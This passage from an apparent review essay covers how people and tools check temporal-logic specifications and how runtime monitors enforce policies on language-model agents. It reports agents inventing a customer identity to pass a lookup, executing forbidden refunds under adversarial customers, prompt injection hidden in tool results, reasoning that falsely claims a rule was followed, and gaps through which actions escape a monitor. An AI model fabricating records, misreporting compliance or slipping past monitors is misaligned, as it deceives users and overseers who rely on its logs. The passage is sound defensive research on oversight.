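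A losing run that satisfies a specification proves that the specification is invalid, but winning runs are only weak evidence that it is valid. In the example above, a participant could draw three different winning routes that satisfy both rules and still give the wrong answer. Participants were also often unsure which runs satisfied the specification. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs they drew broke it. When the specification was invalid, correct answers were less likely than wrong ones to come with runs that satisfied it. Some participants therefore reached the right answer by drawing a run that broke the specification, which does not show that the specification is invalid.

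Hurley and colleagues did not find the bias towards "valid" again, as accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. They had changed the game, the answer options and the task, so it is hard to say why. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, since it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group.

One participant described a better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules could prevent it. A model checker searches for violating runs in the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest two ideas that they did not test. One is to train people to look for violating runs, and they wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes in their work, would do better than experts in logic. The other is to have software find runs that only just satisfy the specification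 and show them to the reviewer. STL is well suited to this because it can measure how narrowly a run satisfies a formula.

### Readers with training in logic

Most participants in these two experiments were new to formal logic, and an engineer who works with specifications every day might do much better. Siu and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments that recruited only people with some training.

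In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied students in courses that used LTL and researchers who already knew it. Participants translated English into LTL and LTL into English, and decided whether particular runs satisfied a formula. They did fairly well at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes in the other direction. Some misunderstood what "eventually" and "until" mean. Others left out an "always" or an "eventually", or added one by accident.

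Such a mistake can make a rule almost useless. If an engineer writes the delivery robot's hazard rule as ¬hazard instead of G ¬hazard, the formula applies only to the first state. A verifier would then correctly report that any robot starting outside the hazard complies, even one that drives into the hazard on its next move.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about particular runs and found that these participants had done better than those in their own study. In all but one comparison, the participants were right significantly more often than they were wrong. The exception concerned runs that violated the formula, which may reflect the same bias towards saying yes. The participants had only two possible answers and judged one run at a time instead of all runs.

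Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Seven Lesser Known Myths of Formal Methods* (1996), tested computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software. They found that even these experts often relied on the habits of everyday language instead of logic. One such habit is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule. For example, if the rule is "if the alarm sounds, the robot stops", a log entry that shows the robot stopping matches the rule's wording, but a violation can appear only in an entry that shows the robot moving. The experts were also more likely to reason informally when a specification referred to familiar real-world things, as most specifications for robots do.

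Years of experience with formal methods were the best predictor of accuracy in this research. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In 2014, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results for students in a course on specification and verification. The students' scores fell as the questions required more than recognising a symbol. They were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols in Z, 79% about logical implications, and 63% about incomplete operations.

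Trained readers therefore do better than novices but still make serious mistakes. No experiment described here measures how well experienced engineers judge specifications for a system they know well. Such engineers would have more practice than participants who learned the rules of a game that day. They would also have more reason to be careful, since Siu and colleagues paid a small bonus for each correct answer but did not penalize wrong ones. But real specifications are usually longer, and real opponents move. Siu and colleagues warn against treating their figures as estimates of human performance on real robots.

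These questions are also artificial, because the conditions for winning are exact and a model checker could have answered every one. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this. They needed questions with known answers, so they used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. They argue that people who cannot check a specification against such a simple goal will probably struggle with a vague one. An engineer who can state the goal exactly should use a verifier to check the specification against it, and have people judge what no formula captures.

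### Predicting a single action

People do much better when they only have to work out what an agent will do in one situation. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained small decision trees to drive a simulated car. Each leaf of a tree contains a short formula for the car's acceleration and lane changes. The researchers showed 34 people a tree, the same tree written as a paragraph, and a neural network. For each one, participants calculated the outputs for three sets of inputs.

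Participants calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's. They were faster with both the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The tree and the text did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Accuracy did not improve with practice. It was highest on the first set of inputs, perhaps because people grew tired or the later questions were harder. A picture of the traffic did not help much either.

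These results are unsurprising, because a tree requires far less arithmetic than a network. A person can find a tree's output by answering a few yes-or-no questions and evaluating one short formula, whereas finding a network's output requires computing a weighted sum for every unit in every layer.

Paleja and colleagues describe the trees as "quicker to validate", but their participants only calculated single outputs. To confirm that the car never causes a collision, a person would have to work out which traffic situations can follow each action and what the tree does in each of them, then repeat this for the whole journey. They would have to do this for every starting situation and everything the other drivers might do.

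The delivery robot shows how quickly the task grows. Anyone can predict the robot's next move from a given cell using the few rules for its long route. Confirming that it delivers the parcel means following it through eight cells, which is still easy. But if the robot can slip, the reader also has to consider every cell it might slip into, what it would do there under the rules, and where it might slip next. The rules are as readable as before, but reading them is now a small part of the work. Checking all runs is also harder for a computer than checking one trace.

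The kind of mistake also matters. People can check their prediction of a single action by watching the agent, but if they overlook a losing run, they will not find out until that run occurs.

### Asking to see what an agent does

People can watch an agent instead of reading its policy, provided they can find the relevant moments. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets people search for video clips of an agent by describing its behaviour. Early testers typed their requests in plain English, but many, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague for a computer to use. The researchers replaced the text box with menus, where users choose how a clip should start and end and can add a constraint on what happens in between. The system turns these choices into a formula in a version of LTL for finite traces and searches recorded clips for matches.

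Forty people without training in logic learned in about ten minutes to use the system with a simulated car on a highway. They then answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each, matching search requests with clips or English descriptions. Random guessing would give 25%. The researchers left out two people who had finished unusually quickly. On four of the six questions, about 90% of the remaining participants were right. Most of the wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from misunderstanding or ignoring the constraint on the middle of the clip. That constraint is the part that can cover a whole run, as in "the car stays behind another car throughout".

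Menus make temporal logic more usable, but these questions were much easier than those in the capture-the-flag experiment. Participants only had to recognise which clip or sentence fitted a request, without having to think about clips they had not seen.

In another experiment, 13 graduate students tried to work out what was wrong with a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Eight students used the search system, and the other five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an existing program that picks out moments it rates as important. Four of the eight search users identified the trigger exactly, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. The groups' average scores were 1.88 and 1.4 out of 3, respectively.

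With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The students who watched HIGHLIGHTS had also made better guesses before they began testing them. Three of these five then gave up the correct answer for a vaguer one. One student explained that even 100 more videos would not help, because they needed a video that could refute their idea. Students with the search system could look for one. For example, someone who suspected that being in lane 2 was enough to trigger the fault could search for clips of the car in lane 2 but not above another car.

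A search like this is similar to looking for a counterexample, but it covers only the recorded clips. The method is therefore a form of testing in which people choose which cases to look at.

### Teaching people how a robot decides

Researchers have also tried to teach people a robot's policy so that they can predict its behaviour in new situations. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, in which students explain and correct a wrong answer. In one task, a taxi had to deliver a package on a small grid. Each step carried a penalty and driving through mud added another, so the best route depended on the relative sizes of these penalties. Participants watched the taxi choose routes and then took short tests with feedback.

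The 39 participants were in three groups. One group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its predictions, and the third received an incorrect route, said what was wrong with it and corrected it. The incorrect routes were typical mistakes from an earlier study, such as cutting through the mud when going round it was better. Everyone took a test at the end, and 30 people took another about a day later.

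The results did not support any of Narayan's six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they predicted the right route, how serious their errors were, or how much they remembered. The groups that gave explanations or corrected mistakes did slightly better on the later test than on the earlier one, while the third group did slightly worse. Narayan presents this in the thesis abstract as evidence of better retention, but the difference was not significant, and the study, with 30 people, was too small to settle the question.

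Narayan also sorted participants by how they explained their answers. Those who reasoned about costs and trade-offs tended to predict routes better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the goal. The comparison groups had only one to four people each, and good learners may simply be more likely to reason this way.

### Choosing between formulas by judging runs

People may make fewer mistakes if they do not have to read the formula at all. Suppose an engineer writes that the delivery robot "must not enter the locked room before it has a permit", and two formulas seem to fit:

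- ¬room W permit
- ¬room U permit

Few people would notice what separates them. But a program can find a *distinguishing run*, which satisfies one formula and violates the other. For formulas φ₁ and φ₂, it asks a model checker for a run that satisfies

(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂).

The long route is such a run, because the robot never enters the locked room and never collects a permit. The program shows this run to the engineer, who can judge whether it is acceptable without knowing what either symbol means. If it is acceptable, the specification should use W rather than U.

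In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use this technique to choose among many candidate formulas that a language model produces from a requirement in English. When the user accepts a run, their tool, ARTEMIS, discards every formula that forbids it, and when the user rejects a run, it discards every formula that allows it. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, compares two candidates at a time, so it may need n − 1 runs to choose among n formulas. ARTEMIS looks for a run that about half of the remaining formulas allow, so that either answer removes about half, and ten answers can be enough for 1,000 candidates. Such a run does not always exist. For instance, if no run satisfies more than one candidate, rejecting a run removes at most one.

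ARTEMIS also breaks a requirement into parts and presents questions about each one separately, which keeps the runs simple, with an average of 3.3 variables and about three steps. In tests on requirements for medical ventilators, autopilots, robots and other systems, ARTEMIS needed at most 11 runs to settle on a formula, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. For requirements with more than ten candidate formulas, LTLTalk needed about 2.5 times as many runs as ARTEMIS on average.

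In these tests, a program simulated the user by accepting or rejecting each run according to an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. Mendoza and colleagues state that judging a run is often easier than judging a formula, but they did not test this. The claim is plausible, since a user only has to compare one short run with what they want. Participants did better on single runs in the LTL experiments than on whole specifications in the capture-the-flag game. This offers only limited support for the claim, because the LTL participants were comparing runs with formulas, not with their own intentions.

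Any wrong answer from the person permanently discards the right formula. If a person judged each run correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting ten answers all right would be about 60%. With 93 answers, it would be less than 1%. Asking fewer questions therefore reduces the risk of error as well as the work, but a careful engineer would still want to repeat some questions or have a colleague answer them too.

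The method also works only if the right formula is among the candidates. For the comparison with LTLTalk, Mendoza and colleagues added expert-written formulas to ensure this, but a real user has no such guarantee. If every candidate for the hazard rule omits the same hazard, no distinguishing run will reveal the omission, because the candidates do not differ on it.

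## Checking language-model agents through their records and stated reasoning

A language-model agent acts by making *tool calls*. The model writes the name of a program and its inputs, such as "look up order 52". The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A log of these calls is a trace, so a monitor can check it against a formula without analysing the model. Dantas and colleagues describe this approach, runtime monitoring, as the most mature way to enforce rules on such agents.

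### Why engineers check one run at a time

To prove that a language-model agent complies on every run, a verifier would have to analyse the model and its environment together. The largest network in the 2025 verification competition had 138 million parameters, while the open models in the experiments below have between 4 and 32 billion. Their environment includes customers, websites and files. Nobody has a complete formal model of these, and researchers dispute whether a partial one would be enough.

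An engineer can avoid analysing the model by assuming that it might output anything. Dantas and colleagues describe one such system, AgentVerify, which treats the model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine and checks LTL rules on the machine. The proof holds whatever the model writes, but it can only cover rules that the surrounding software enforces. For example, if the software refuses all refunds until an identity check has succeeded, no model output can break that rule. Their review puts AgentVerify among the studies with a high risk of bias.

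Other tools check an agent's workflow before it runs. AgentProof extracts a graph of the possible steps and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. But this approach works only if developers fix the possible steps in advance, and most deployed agents choose each step based on what they have just found. In the review, 15 of the 38 studies check plans before the agent acts, mostly with fixed workflows. Eight check during the run and six afterwards. The verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software engineering task may need hundreds.

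### A refund rule and its log

The following example is based on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Suppose the shop has this policy:

> Before refunding an order, the agent must identify the customer who placed it and get that customer's approval. The refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

Rules like this are easiest to write with an operator that looks backwards. Let O p ("once") be true if p was true at some earlier point. For every order x, the rule is then

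G (refund(x) → O identified(x) ∧ O approved(x) ∧ allowed(x)).

Here identified(x) means a lookup has returned the customer who placed order x, approved(x) means the log records that customer's approval for a refund of x, and allowed(x) means the money goes to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Ordinary LTL has no variables such as x, so monitors for these agents often use richer logics that can compare values from different log entries.

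The monitor checks each call before the software runs it.

| Step | Proposed call | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up the customer by email | customer 17 | inconclusive |
| 2 | read order 52 | placed by customer 17, paid by card | inconclusive |
| 3 | record approval to refund order 52 to PayPal | recorded | inconclusive |
| 4 | refund order 52 to PayPal | blocked | false |
| 5 | refund order 52 to the card | refunded | inconclusive |
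| 6 | end the session | ended | true |

At step 4, the agent has identified the customer and recorded an approval, but the destination is wrong. No later action could correct that refund, so the verdict is "false". The monitor blocks the call, so the refund never happens and the remaining log still complies. If the monitor could only observe, the run would have permanently violated the rule. After step 5, the verdict is inconclusive because another refund might follow. Once the session ends, the monitor can treat the log as a finite trace and return "true".

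Checking each step takes little computation because this monitor only has to store which customers the agent has identified and which refunds they have approved. Violations of other rules can only be confirmed later. If the policy also requires a receipt after every refund, the monitor cannot report a missing receipt until the session ends.

### What a clean log leaves open

The log now contains no violation, even though the customer approved a refund to PayPal and received one to the card. Step 5 passes because the formula requires only some earlier approval of a refund for order 52. The shop may have meant to require approval of the payment method too. An engineer could add the method to the approval condition, but only after noticing that it was missing.

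A log entry can also be misleading. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, describe a τ-bench run in which the customer was reluctant to give identifying details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 instead. According to the paper, the tool accepted this and the agent completed the task. The log records a successful lookup, so detecting the problem would require an additional rule about where the name came from. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that the agent did not retrieve in an earlier tool call, but have not tested this.

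Approvals have the same problem. If the agent itself records that the customer agreed, the entry looks the same whether or not the agent asked them.

Some actions do not appear in an agent's record. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, assume that their monitor receives a complete record of tool calls, but point out that the monitor cannot see computations inside an opaque script. A monitor that reads only tool calls would also miss an agent that reveals another customer's address in an ordinary reply. Agents can also reach a forbidden result through actions that no rule covers.

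A log without violations shows compliance only for the run it records. But if a monitor checks every call in every session and blocks those that would break the rule, the model and monitor together comply on every run, even though nobody has verified the model. This guarantee depends on an accurate log, a monitor that the agent cannot bypass, and a formula that expresses the rule the shop intended.

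### Translating English rules into logic

A monitor applies its formula exactly, so any mistake in translating the policy into that formula affects the verdicts. Language models can draft translations. In their review, Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90% of the LTL formulas written by leading models are grammatically correct, but a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. The review's figures for correct meaning are much lower and come from the benchmark in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024).

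They asked models to turn English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Two PDDL files can look different and still describe the same problem, for instance because one leaves out a goal fact that has to be true anyway. The researchers therefore wrote a program that compares meanings:

1. Represent the objects and facts in each file as a graph.
2. Add any goal facts that must be true given the others.
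3. Look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were grammatically correct and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. An engineer who tested the translations only by running a planner would have accepted nearly all of them. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained for the task, described the right problem in 34.2% of its files.

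These figures provide little evidence about refund rules. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, and none was a safety rule. The models date from 2024. Many errors also came from one narrow mistake. The models labelled objects with types that the supplied definitions did not use, probably because similar files in their training data used types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

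Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, ran a test closer to the refund example. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop policy from τ-bench into the language of their monitor, Agent-C. An agent controlled by these rules conformed in every run and completed 42.1% of its tasks, the same results as with rules the researchers had written by hand. The two sets of rules differed because the model tended to add unnecessary checks.

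This is encouraging, but it concerns one policy and one agent. The two sets of rules may also disagree on some logs even though their scores are equal. A solver could search for such a log, as with the distinguishing runs in the previous section, and a person could then decide which verdict is right. That would be safer than asking the person to proofread the formulas, which people often misjudge.

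### Blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks

Dantas and colleagues report that a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. They describe this as the most consequential finding in their review and conclude that enforcement reduces safe completion, an effect they call the *verifier tax*.

Both figures come from Sah and colleagues, who tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task three times. In the basic set-up, the model called tools directly. In another, called Triad-Safety, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each proposed call against the policy. The model could revise a rejected call, but after three rejections in a row, the software ran the last version anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5%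 of runs.

The monitor in this experiment was therefore a language model given English instructions, with no formal guarantee that it would catch anything. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the share completed without breaking any rule.

| Model and domain | Completed, no reviewer | Safely, no reviewer | Completed, with reviewer | Safely, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
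| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

These results do not support the review's conclusion. Safe completion was already close to zero without a reviewer, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four cases. Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents invented identifiers because the monitor had blocked the legitimate route, but the agent that looked up "John Doe" had no reviewer. A simpler explanation is that these models often invent identifiers, with or without a monitor.

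The reviewer stopped 94% of non-compliant calls when GPT-OSS-20B worked in the shop, but almost every completed task in that setting still involved a violation. The reviewer and the researchers' audit probably counted different things. The audit was a program that looked for identifiers with no source in the earlier record, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer working from text alone struggles to trace where an identifier came from.

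Reviewing increased computation, with the model processing 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per task. Runs with no reviewer rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time. The success rate was 18.7% for runs with rejections but no tool errors, and 7.7% for runs with both.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims as "very low", their lowest rating, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the PDDL figures and the verifier tax. The other two claims, rated "moderate", are the figure for grammatical LTL and the finding that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases.

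The review also missed ten eligible studies that were available at the time of its original search. Three of its authors agreed on these ten when they repeated the search in September 2026.

### Making the agent choose another call

Agent-C uses a formal check and never runs a call that fails it. For each call the model proposes, it takes these steps:

1. Read any facts the rules mention from the tools' data, such as how the customer paid for an order.
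2. Add the proposed call to the log.
3. Use a solver to search for some continuation of this log that satisfies every rule.
4. Run the call if the solver finds a continuation. Otherwise, discard the call and have the model write another.

The third step separates a verdict of "false" from the other two, because a call fails only if no continuation can satisfy the rules. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call, so a timeout may make the agent less useful but cannot allow a violation. After a set number of failed attempts, the software records an error message and the session continues without the call.

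With open models, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the call and make the rejected choice less likely. Companies that host closed models do not reveal enough about the model's probabilities for this, so Agent-C must resend the whole prompt.

Kamath and colleagues also used τ-bench. In the table, a run *conforms* if it breaks none of the encoded rules, and the last two columns count tasks that the agent completed in a conforming run. With Agent-C, every run conformed.

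| Model and domain | Conforming runs, no monitor | Completed and conforming, no monitor | Completed and conforming, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, shop | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

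The paper reports "100% conformance", meaning that all tool calls satisfied the rules the researchers had written. They proved that Agent-C approves a call only if the log can still satisfy those rules, so the figure follows from the design as long as the software has no bugs. The figure does not cover what the agent writes to customers, or any part of the policy that the researchers left out of the rules. An added tool records the customer's approval, so the guarantee also depends on that record being true. The proof for whole sessions covers only those that end normally, not those that end with an error because a required action, such as sending a receipt, is missing.

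An agent can also conform to its specification without completing its task. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the encoded rules in every airline run but completed fewer than half of the tasks.

The last column counts a task only if the run conforms, so an agent that used to complete a task while breaking a rule gains a point when Agent-C makes it follow the rule. The improvement therefore does not show that more customers got what they asked for. Still, the results show that enforcement need not ruin performance, even for an 8-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark that Sah and colleagues used. The two studies differ in their models, rules and definitions of a violation, so comparing them does not reveal which difference best explains their contrasting results.

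Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial scenarios for each domain, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the shop scenarios. In one, it tried to refund a credit-card order to PayPal, which its instructions prohibited. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request. The checks slowed ordinary tasks. For Qwen3-32B, a task took 480 seconds on average instead of 333.

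### Following a value through the log

VIGIL checks agents that use *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. A skill's documentation often contains rules in English, but usually nothing enforces them. Many of these rules apply to a sequence of calls, each of which is allowed on its own.

Li and colleagues give an example from a system that processes video for a self-driving car. One skill estimates how the camera moved, and another uses the estimate to mark moving objects. An estimate that needs validation must have it before another skill uses it:

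G (needs_validation(x) ∧ use(x) → O validated(x)).

In a recorded run, the agent checked the format of the final result but never validated the estimate. The result passed the check, although an error in the estimate could have made a pedestrian look like part of the background.

To detect the missing step, the monitor must match the estimate the second skill uses to the one the first skill produced. VIGIL converts each raw tool call into an event with named inputs and outputs, and fills in the rule with the values from that run. A solver then checks whether the next call would contradict the rule. If it would, the solver returns a set of conflicting facts that shows the engineer which call is at fault.

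On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver's answers follow from the facts and formulas it receives, so the mistakes must come from converting calls into events, from translating the rules, or from the labels. Kamath and colleagues judged Agent-C's runs by the rules they had encoded, so its 100% is not directly comparable with VIGIL's results. An error in encoding a rule would lower VIGIL's score but not Agent-C's.

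Li and colleagues also monitored 216 runs with published skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34 of them. One violation revealed a defect in NVIDIA's specifications for skills that work together, which the maintainer acknowledged. Monitoring can therefore expose mistakes in a specification if somebody investigates the alarms.

### Training an agent with a monitor's verdicts

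Blocking a tool call does not change the model, which may propose the same call again in the next session. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a monitor's verdicts to train the model. The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For instance, an attacker might put a message in a bank account record telling the agent to transfer money to a stranger.

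Yu wrote a one-page policy for each of three areas (banking, travel and office work) and used existing software to turn it into rules that a program can check. The program keeps the user's own messages separate from text returned by tools, so an instruction hidden in a tool result does not count as the user's request. Training then had four steps:

1. Let the model attempt each task several times, and have the program judge every call.
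2. Train the model on successful runs with no forbidden calls.
3. Pair each of these runs with one that contains a forbidden call, cut off just after the first such call.
4. Train the model to prefer the compliant run in each pair.

On tasks kept out of training, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one forbidden call fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Qwen3-4B improved by a similar amount.

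Yu compared different choices of bad examples to find out what caused the improvement. All versions used the same good examples.

| Bad examples used in training | Runs with a forbidden call |
|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden call | 10.3% |
| Any failed runs | 20.2% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% |
| Failed runs with no forbidden call | 31.9% |

The model complied better after training when more of the bad examples contained a forbidden call. Training also reduced violations from 37.7% to 11.0% under an unfamiliar form of attack, and from 34.8% to 16.7% in an area that was left out of training and had its own rules.

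The same program chose the training examples and scored the results, so the experiment measures compliance with the program's rules, including any errors in them. Some rules were too strict. In 26 of 71 successful training runs with a forbidden call, the call made a change that the user had requested. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as making a booking, success fell from 64.3% to 0% in the one training run for which Yu gives separate figures. The travel agent may have become more compliant partly by no longer acting. Success rose on office tasks that required changes, so the overall average hides the loss on travel tasks.

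After training, about one run in ten still contained a forbidden call, so the guarantee still has to come from the monitor. With the monitor on, the share of runs in which it intervened fell from 39.2% to 8.8%, so users see fewer blocked actions.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This explanation is more closely connected to the agent's behaviour than one written afterwards, because it becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next tool call. It can still be incomplete or wrong. The model also reads the rest of the conversation, and something there may affect the call without appearing in the reasoning.

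An agent's stated reasoning can reveal things that the log does not. Suppose the agent that looked up "John Doe" had first written, "The customer won't give a name, so I will make one up." A reader would have known at once that the lookup was improper, because such an admission is strong evidence of a violation. But the lookup would have been just as improper if the agent had written nothing of the kind, so reasoning without an admission is only weak evidence of compliance.

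An agent can also claim to have followed a rule when it has not. In the video example, the model might treat the format check as the validation the rule requires and write that everything has been validated. Li and colleagues keep the agent's interpretation of the rules out of VIGIL's verdicts for this reason, and also because an attacker who plants instructions in a document can influence the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

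Having a language model review the reasoning or plan does not remove the problem. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which reviewing models found up to 90% of the errors in plans for household robots and other physical agents, and in the best case raised no false alarms, but they rate the study's risk of bias as high. They also warn that a model that produces an unsafe plan may justify it when asked to criticise it. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the same model planned, acted and reviewed, and the rate of safe completion stayed below 5% even when the reviewer's instructions included the policy.

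Meta uses LlamaFirewall, part of which scans an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent is no longer pursuing the user's goal. According to the review, the whole system reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo by 90%, to 1.75%. The system also detects malicious prompts and checks for insecure code, so this figure does not show how much scanning the reasoning contributed.

A more direct test of stated reasoning is to change one thing in the input and see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, but its reasoning does not mention the change, the reasoning has left out a cause. The test covers only the inputs tried, and developers have to repeat it for each new model because training can alter how much the stated reasoning reveals.

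Stated reasoning is more useful as a list of claims to check. If an agent writes that the customer gave an email address in her second message, a program can look for the address there. If it writes that she approved a refund to the card, the program can search for that approval. The program can then reject any call based on a false claim, so it can use the agent's reasoning without trusting the agent, just as a checker can use a planner's invariant without trusting the planner. These checks would have caught both the invented name and the missing approval in the refund example, as long as the agent had to cite a source for each.

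No log entry can confirm a claim about why the model made a choice, such as "I chose the card because the policy requires it". That would require analyzing the model's internal calculations. So far, the methods described earlier cover only tiny transformers or single layers of small language models. A proof that a particular reason led to a particular tool call would have to cover the whole model and repeat the analysis for every word the model wrote before the call.
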